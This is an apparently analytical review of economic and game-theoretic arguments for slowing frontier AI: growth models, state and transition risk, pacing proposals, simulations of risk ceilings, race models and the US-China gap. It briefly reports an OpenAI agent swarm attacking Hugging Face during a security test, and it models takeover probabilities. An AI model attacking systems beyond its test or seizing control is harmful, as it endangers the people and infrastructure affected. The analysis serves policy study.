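Most models used to forecast growth from AI do not include the possibility of catastrophe, so they can estimate the cost of delay but not its benefits. One of the most detailed is Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025), in which investment buys compute, compute lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

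*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Actual investment was about 0.8% of world output in 2026, even after very rapid growth. The paper's figure is so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work, it would be worth spending tens of trillions of dollars to reach that point even one year sooner.

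Potlogea and Ho then made the model more cautious. They assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, and that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The best level of investment fell to 15% of world output, still nearly 20 times the actual share.

Potlogea and Ho don't know exactly why real investment is so much lower than in the GATE model. Investors may expect taxes or regulation, or may know about obstacles that the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of building robots for physical work, the time businesses need to adopt new technology, and the effects of weak competition. The model also leaves out factors that could speed up growth, such as AI that rapidly improves its own software. Its default projection of 23% world growth in 2027 looks far too high, and Potlogea and Ho call it extremely unlikely. Epoch AI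 also warns that GATE's results are not its own forecasts.

GATE also assumes a single planner who invests for the whole world. In a review of the model, the economist Ben Golub called this a reasonable starting point but said it limits the policy questions the model can be used to study. For example, a model with separate companies could show how they respond to a tax or subsidy.

Potlogea and Ho's case for more investment leaves out the harm that AI could cause, which is the most important omission for a decision about speed. They say that readers should weigh this harm against their argument. A rough way to do so is to use Jones's estimate that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, which makes one percentage point of extinction risk equivalent to losing 1.8 years of consumption. If people everywhere valued their lives at the same multiple, and the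 world consumed three-quarters of its $128 trillion output, that loss would be about $170 trillion. If reaching full automation a year sooner were worth $50 trillion, an added extinction risk of more than about 0.3 percentage points would outweigh the benefit.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

All of these comparisons assume that staying at the current level of technology adds no new risk of extinction. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner question this. In Goff's (2025) summary, they distinguish a *state risk*, which lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology, from a *transition risk*, which comes from inventing a new technology and disappears once it is established. The danger of nuclear war is a state risk, while the first launch of a superintelligent AI would be mostly a transition risk.

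Faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the time a society spends at each dangerous stage. If the world faces a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe for the 50 years it takes to develop better protection, the total risk is about 5%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the total risk would be about 2.5%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and fall later, and faster growth would bring the safer period forward.

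Faster progress doesn't change the total transition risk if a society will run the same dangerous experiments either way, but it increases that risk if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous. In a newer version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in the second case the safest speed can be limited, but is never zero while any state risk remains.

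A simple formula shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Let v be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. Let S be the total state risk at today's speed and R the total transition risk. If doubling the speed doubles the danger of each experiment:

Total risk ≈ S ÷ v + R × v

The total is lowest when v equals the square root of S ÷ R.

| State risk at today's speed | Transition risk at today's speed | Safest speed |
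|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2.2 times today's |
| 5% | 5% | today's |
| 5% | 20% | half of today's |

People who consider AI itself the main danger should therefore want slower progress, while those who worry more about existing threats should want it faster. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

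The 2024 paper's case for speed is weaker for frontier AI alone, because the paper considers technology speeding up across all sectors at once. Under a limit on frontier training, vaccines, clean energy and most other protective technology could still advance, though more slowly if they depended on frontier models. Such a limit could lower transition risk from AI without greatly prolonging the world's exposure to other dangers.

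Another objection is that wealth may not make countries more careful. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, argued that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Rivalry between developers could similarly weaken the link between growth and safety.

### One decision under two sets of values

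Jones's second model can show which assumption matters most. Suppose that γ is 2 and that adopting AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% but carry an immediate 10% chance of extinction. The two cases below differ only in whether AI also halves mortality. The wellbeing figures have no natural unit, so only their relative size matters.

| | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing without AI | 325 | 325 |
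| Wellbeing with AI, if people survive | 342 | 458 |
| Expected wellbeing with AI, after the 10% risk | 308 | 412 |
| Highest acceptable risk | 4.9% | 29% |
| Better choice | Reject AI | Adopt AI |

A fall in mortality of about 11%, rather than a halving, is enough to reverse the decision. It would raise life expectancy from 100 to 112 years. Faster growth alone could not reverse the decision, since even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Lower risk aversion could, but only if γ fell to about 1.5.

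In the case with halved mortality, waiting five years is better than adopting AI at once if safety work lowers the risk from 10% to below about 7.6% in that time, a relative fall of a little over 5% a year. This assumes that ordinary growth and deaths continue during the wait.

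## Simulations of proposals to slow the frontier

Waiting makes AI safer only if researchers use the time for effective safety work, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of that work removes. The evidence for the 2026 proposals to slow development therefore comes mostly from simulations whose most important inputs are guesses. The burden the proposals would impose also varies widely, from two weeks of working with an older model to years without a stronger one.

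### Four rules for American companies

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes four rules the US government could impose.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. It needs little preparation, and the group sees it as a stopgap. Companies would keep earning money but give up frontier training and any safety research that needs compute. They could weaken the pause by producing training data before it starts, and their engineers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

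Another rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The table applies these shares to the five leading labs, which will spend about $170 billion on compute in 2026 according to the central estimate above. We assume that half of this spending now goes to R&D and that 5% of R&D spending goes to safety.

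| Use of compute | Assumed split in 2026 | With the minimum shares |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $85 billion | $119 billion |
| Safety research | $4 billion | $43 billion |
| Capability research | $81 billion | $9 billion |

Under the proposal, capability research would fall by about 90% and safety research would grow tenfold, while total spending stayed the same. Inspectors would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would therefore pay the full cost of improvements that every rival could use. However, companies might keep their best production code out of published experiments, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

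A third rule lets companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule has little effect if AI contributes little to research, but if AI does most of the research, it slows progress a lot, mainly at the most dangerous stage. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. The group recommends adopting either this rule or the minimum shares, but not both.

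The last rule limits risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month. A company that could show its work was safe could keep developing AI quickly. But companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

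The 1% comes from a worked example with three frontier companies. At full speed, they take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time is 75%, and the risk cap lowers it to about 40%. A 40% risk spread evenly over three companies and 18 months is about 0.9% per company per month. If the cap also lengthened the period by a year, the same total risk would be about 0.6% per company per month.

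Even a 1% monthly risk is very high compared with limits in other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be far worse.

In August the group considered a well-run risk cap the ideal rule, partly because fixing compute shares adds most of the extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. The group has since changed its mind, and in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers caps on the compute used for AI research.

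### Plan A

The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, so American rules alone could delay the frontier by only about that long. Its larger proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is an international agreement that could delay it by years and perhaps decades.

Plan A would require more in return. Companies would publish all their AI research, not just safety work, and modify their chips to run finished models but not train new ones. Users would also wait much longer for the benefits of stronger models. Unused compute would pile up during the agreement, so development could become very fast if the agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against a race with the stockpiled chips.

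Lifland now wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a deal such as Plan A. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, more than any country's lead would allow.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a much shorter delay would be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and government power to block unsafe releases. By September he also wanted slower progress, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

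He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, and that the extra time would be more useful with today's models.

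Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would finally seek a global agreement. He expects coordination to protect the companies' commercial position and the American lead. That is plausible if every serious competitor takes part, but a company that slowed down alone would have no such protection.

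In November, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but proposed a legal speed limit. A company would have to wait 60–90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

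Lifland estimated how much time these steps would buy:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide ranges. The first row also makes the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. At best, the speed limit would therefore provide less than half of the year or two that Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from the other parts of his plan.

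Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI will become extremely dangerous after six more generations of models. Six waits would add up to 84 days if research stopped during each one. But researchers can keep using the previous model, so Lifland's estimate of two to four weeks is more realistic.

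The voluntary steps are also a small burden on Anthropic. Its researchers work with a slightly older model for two weeks, and Parekh reports that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about competition with China by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow down or restrain China, must balance this worry against the need for safety, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

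### Slowing down only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a conditional slowdown in August 2026, in response to an open letter from AI company employees. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against cyber and biological attacks.

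IFP's plan would have almost no downside if the dangerous capabilities never arrive. IFP wants early measures to target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the risks turn out to be low. They should also not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could easily misuse. One of its 23 recommendations is to give the US government's AI testing centre a budget of at least $84 million a year, which is less than 0.01% of AI investment in 2026.

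The weakness is that governments may set the thresholds too late. In August, IFP found only limited evidence that AI was speeding up AI progress. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest pace of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an outside investigation that the company had already crossed it. A government that had chosen a similar threshold would have had three months to prepare.

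### How Gan's model works

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan uses the AI Futures Project's worked example to study whether a limit on risk and a limit on delay can both be met, which none of these proposals shows.

Gan simulates development from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. A lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Stronger models also help with research, so by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. As a result, half of the capability gain and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months.

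There are two kinds of danger, similar to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state and transition risks. *State hazard* comes from operating a model, and *step hazard* from advancing to a stronger one. Here, step hazard depends only on how far capability advances, not on how fast.

Suppose that operating models at one stage carries a risk of 1% a month and that advancing through the stage carries a total risk of 5%. Taking five months leads to a total risk of about 10%, while taking ten leads to about 15%. Slowing down by itself therefore makes things worse. It helps only if safety research lowers the hazards in the meantime:

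Hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety knowledge gained on one model protects all later ones. But extra compute for safety research has diminishing returns, so giving it all the compute, 20 times its usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

In the model, a regulator promises to limit catastrophe risk to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies (the *ceiling*) and to delay no capability by more than 12 months (the *deadline*). The regulator must choose the rules before knowing how productive safety research is.

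Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap would lower the total risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to reach 40%, each month of research at the usual share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This "fitted productivity" is still a guess, since no experiment has measured it.

### Can a regulator keep both promises?

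The feasibility test takes four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average.
2. The ceiling for all three companies together is 0.0492 a month. Since 2.82 ÷ 0.0492 is about 57, safety research must make the hazard 57 times smaller, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. Before rounding, the total is 17.2 months.
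4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, so the limit is 30 months.

The 17.2 months fit within the limit, but less productive research would take longer:

| Productivity compared with the fitted value | Minimum months of safety research | Within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.2 | yes |
| 75% | 22.9 | yes |
| 57% | 30 | just |
| 50% | 34.4 | no |
| 25% | 68.8 | no |

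No rule can satisfy both promises below 57%, and a rule might still fail above that level because the test leaves no compute for building the stronger models.

Gan therefore designs a policy to meet both goals. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and stops improving its models. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original 18-month development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and put the other 87.5% into safety research. This policy meets both goals if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. Between 57% and 69%, the paper leaves the question open.

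The result depends heavily on the guess of 40%. If experts thought the risk cap would lower the total risk only to 60%, each month of research would remove about 3.6% of later hazard. With the same ceiling, Gan's formulas then give a minimum of about 31.5 months, and the two promises cannot both be kept.

### What customers and companies give up

Gan measures the cost as the loss in the value of AI services to customers. That value rises with the quality of the models and the compute used to serve them. The strict policy below is the one just described. Under the cheaper policy, compute goes only to safety research for 7.5 months, and is then split between capability research (21%), safety research (40%) and customers (39%).

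| Policy | Productivity | Five-year service value lost | Two-year service value lost | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Strict policy | 69% | 13% | 100% | 8% |
| Strict policy | 100% | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| Cheaper policy | 100% | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

The strict policy at 69% productivity does even better against full speed than the table shows, because weaker safety research would raise the full-speed risk above 75%. The cheaper policy has no margin for error and would exceed the ceiling if productivity were slightly below the fitted value.

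The five-year costs look small because most of the value comes late. Compute keeps doubling every six months, so at full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years alone. Losing all services for the first two years therefore costs 7% of the five-year total. The next six months without service account for the rest of the loss, another 6%.

Going 30 months without customers would be far worse for a company than a 13% loss. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year, so they would lose $270 billion even without revenue growth, and Anthropic would still owe its minimum cloud payments. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the rule, but a lab without revenue would need a great deal of outside money to pay for that growth. This makes the policy with the smaller loss more realistic, even though customers would still lose half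 of the first two years' value.

### How the proposals compare

Gan also simulates rules based on the AI Futures Project's options. Each rule is set to delay some capability by at most a year, which changes some of the original numbers. For example, the minimum shares leave 7.7% of compute for capability research, and the lag on research models is 21 months instead of nine. The table shows the remaining catastrophe risk, compared with 75% at full speed.

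| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Pause, research compute to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 60% | 80% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 87% | 92% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | – |
| More safety compute, no delay | 46% | 68% | 75% |

The two rules that slow capability research and fund safety early do best at the fitted productivity. Moving compute from customers to safety research also helps more than the lag or the risk ceiling, even with no slowdown. If the model is roughly right, how the freed compute is used matters more than the length of the delay.

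The risk ceiling does badly because the simulated companies slow down only when they reach the limit, and then spend many months operating dangerous models just below it. A ceiling of 1.6% a month per company allows a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months. Under the strict policy, the companies do the safety research first, so they meet the same ceiling with a total risk of 2–8%.

The lag and the minimum shares can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because they then only make companies spend longer at each dangerous stage. An early pause still helps a little in that case, because compute grows during the wait and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model in use is already too dangerous.

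Learning early works best if the knowledge still applies to later models. If half of it becomes obsolete, the strict policy needs 107% of the fitted productivity, so it fails. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best start for a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9. This supports Bostrom's preference for a late pause only when both conditions hold.

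### If the starting risk is lower

The 75% full-speed risk is the AI Futures Project's judgment for a worked example, and many forecasters give much lower figures. When Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the productivity limits stayed at 57% and 69%, because Gan lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk and the hazard still had to fall 57-fold.

The last two columns below, calculated from Gan's formulas, show how much risk the strict policy would leave at 69% productivity and how much safety research a regulator would need if the ceiling stayed at 1.6%.

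| Full-speed risk | Monthly ceiling per company, scaled to the risk | Risk left by the strict policy | Minimum research if the ceiling stays at 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6% | 8% | 17.2 months |
| 25% | 0.34% | 1.7% | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.6% | 6.2 months |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 3.2 months |

Under the strict policy, customers lose 13% of five-year value in every row, but the reduction in risk shrinks from 67 percentage points to less than five as the starting risk falls. The starting risk therefore doesn't affect whether Gan's scaled promise is possible, but it greatly affects whether the promise is worth that loss. At Jones's estimate of $100,000 per person for each percentage point, a reduction of almost five points would still be very valuable. A regulator who thinks the risk is 5% could also keep the looser ceiling and need far less safety research.

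If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the strict policy would work at a productivity of 59%. But customers would get nothing for four of the five years, and the service loss would rise from 13% to 43%.

### Slower compute growth and broken rules

Slower compute growth would make the strict policy slightly harder to carry out. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, resuming development after a year would take 25% of compute instead of 12.5%. If everything else stayed the same, the minimum productivity would rise from 69% to about 72%, or to about 78% with no compute growth.

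Without compute growth, customers' losses would change far more, because the later years would no longer be worth much more than the early ones. In 30 months without service, customers would lose roughly 40% of five-year value instead of 13%. A pause that produced no safety knowledge would also stop helping, since the lab would have no extra compute when it resumed.

Gan assumes that every company obeys the rules. Suppose instead that three companies each account for a third of the danger and share no safety knowledge. If two follow the cheaper policy while the third continues at full speed, the total risk is about 40% instead of 8%.

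Companies could also cheat less openly by labelling capability research as safety work. In one of Gan's variants, safety compute is a fifth as effective at advancing capability as ordinary research compute. With a one-year delay, the pause that funds safety research still lowers the risk from 75% to 26%, and the minimum shares lower it to 16%, but the risk ceiling raises it to 99%. A ceiling is also the hardest rule to check, because inspectors can count chips but nobody yet knows how to measure the monthly chance of a catastrophe.

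## Competitive position: race models, measured leads and companies that held back

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to rivals that don't. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The difficulty depends on how much each company could gain by breaking the agreement and how far ahead that company is.

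### Two developers

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simple version of this problem, in which two developers each decide whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes. If only one builds, it either wins or loses control of its AI, and losing control is a disaster for both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

Suppose winning is worth 10 points, losing to the rival costs 10 and a disaster costs 90. With a disaster risk of p, a developer that builds while its rival pauses can expect:

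(1 − p) × 10 − p × 90

The table gives one developer's expected score for each combination of choices.

| | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses and the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, both developers prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by building, whether or not the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to pause needs penalties large enough to cancel the 5 points a developer would gain by cheating.

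At a 20% risk, a developer prefers to pause if it expects its rival to pause, and builds only if it expects the rival to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Neither developer gains by breaking an agreement to pause that the other keeps, but they still need a way to check on each other.

In this example, the switch comes at a risk of 10% because a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If a disaster were 99 times as bad, the switch would come at 1%.

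Two developers can also disagree about the risk. If one believes it is 5% and the other 20%, the first still gains by cheating, and the second has good reason to distrust it. But the example makes cooperation look harder than it may be, because it treats a pause as permanent. Developers that only slow down can still win later, perhaps with a safer system.

### More rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, extend the problem to any number of teams. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, the risk is:

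Risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The risk is zero when μ is at least e × n. The table uses this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, with μ set to 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
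|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity (e) raise the risk in every row. Teams that know nothing about skill are the safest, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety, while a team with a clear lead has less. When everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its advantage over the second team divided by e, so a large enough advantage makes it completely safe.

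In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good.

For example, suppose five equal firms are racing, with a 50% risk of disaster. The winner gains 10 if things go well, and everyone loses 20 if they don't. A firm that quits still expects to lose 10, because the other four carry on. A firm that stays has a one-in-five chance of winning if disaster is avoided, which reduces its expected loss to 9. Staying is slightly better for each firm, although all five would be better off if nobody raced.

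UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work. The model also gives one company a reason to slow down first, because if it credibly commits to being more cautious, its competitors should slow down too.

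### When rivals stop

Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. In their model, only development is dangerous, so firms that stop can safely keep earning money from what they have built. A firm keeps developing as long as the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits exceeds the chance of a disaster that ends all profits.

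Competition raises that gain, because progress also takes customers from the rival. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of progress, while two equal rivals could go on to 3.5. The formulas imply that the total chance of disaster would rise from about 44% to 78% if they did. These percentages depend on invented values, but competition alone accounts for the difference between them.

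The rivals eventually stop if each can immediately see that the other has stopped. If detection is slow, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. When firms strongly suspect that a rival will never stop, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. Faster detection can initially make agreement harder, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first.

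This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases risk, but their teams learn how skilled rivals are and choose a safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond. Inspectors who confirmed that each company had stopped, without revealing how good its AI systems were, could reduce the danger in both models.

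Some evidence also comes from a race game played by pairs of participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Players chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

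The two main predictions failed. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later analysis of 338 participants found that the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about shared catastrophes.

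Races can waste money even if nothing goes wrong with the technology. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *The AI investment race*, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions. Each invests to get ahead of the others, but much of one company's gain is another's loss. Investment ends up about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, or about three times that level if demand for AI responds less to price. For $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026, these ratios would put the best level at $330–670 billion, or 0.26–0.52% of world GDP.

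The GATE growth model instead supports far more investment than companies actually make, because it leaves out the race and projects much larger benefits from automation. A joint slowdown would have a small economic cost under Rungcharoenkitkul's model and an extremely large one under GATE.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Published figures are mostly backward gaps, which measure the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The lead itself is the forward gap, or how long the follower still needs to match the leader's current capability, but it is published less often because it requires a forecast.

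Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Its statistical model assumes that a score depends on the capability of the AI, the difficulty of the benchmark and how sharply scores rise with capability:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

An AI whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, an AI 5 points more capable should score 73%. The model estimates difficulty and capability together, so it can compare AIs that took different tests.

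The table compares this index with other measures. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses its own set of benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's figure comes from tests of hacking skills, described by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. The last row uses Epoch AI's method on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, and comes from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

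| Source | Comparison | Backward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Clark | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tests, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| AI Futures Project | China and the United States, August 2026 | 4–8 months |
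| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the US frontier, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |

The open-weight and Chinese gaps overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The gap on the hacking tests was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller because they are percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% in October. A small percentage can still represent months of work. Kimi K3's estimated score on Epoch AI's index, 155.5, is 3% below the 160 of Anthropic's Fable 5, yet American companies had reached Kimi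 K3's level about five months earlier.

### What the estimates can miss

The choice of benchmarks can change the measured gap more than the choice of model. Kimi K3 was only 1.2–1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to scaling01. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index's weight. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, published its own list of 35 benchmarks, with none for hacking, biology or advanced mathematics.

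Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the US lead, partly because it won a web coding test. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it did far worse than the leading US models at developing software attacks. The size of that gap is uncertain because CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

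Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, comparing public models understates the American lead.

Benchmarks test one copy of a model, while chip controls limit how many copies a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can do. Two countries with equally capable models could therefore have very different prospects. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on copying could help widen the gap to as much as nine months.

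Distillation is a way of copying a stronger model by training another model on its outputs. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say it isn't the only explanation for China's progress. Distillation makes the backward gap a poor guide to how fast a follower could advance without a leader to copy.

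Theft could erase a lead almost immediately, because a company that steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) doesn't need to repeat the training. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so in a race China could get highly capable models soon after American companies build them. Slowing capability work while improving security quickly might even leave the United States with a larger lead. IFP recommends stronger chip controls, action against distillation and better protection of weights to extend the lead and give the government more time.

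### Would a rival need a year to catch up?

The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up is near the top of the range that current trends support. On scaling01's projections, Moonshot AI would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, and Chinese models as a group would match it on 7 March 2027. Those dates are 8.6 and 11 months after the model's announcement in April, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months for the group.

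The time available also depends on when the leader stops. American companies would have had the full 8.6–11 months if they had stopped on the day of the April announcement, but only about five to eight months if they had stopped in mid-July with no better model finished.

The AI Futures Project expects a longer wait because China relies heavily on American models and algorithms. But during a halt, Chinese companies could keep copying existing American models until they caught up. Having no leader to copy would hurt them more once they tried to move ahead. A one-year wait is plausible if American companies also restrict access to their models, or if chip controls slow Chinese research. It is too optimistic if AI speeds up research in China or someone steals a stronger model that an American company has kept private.

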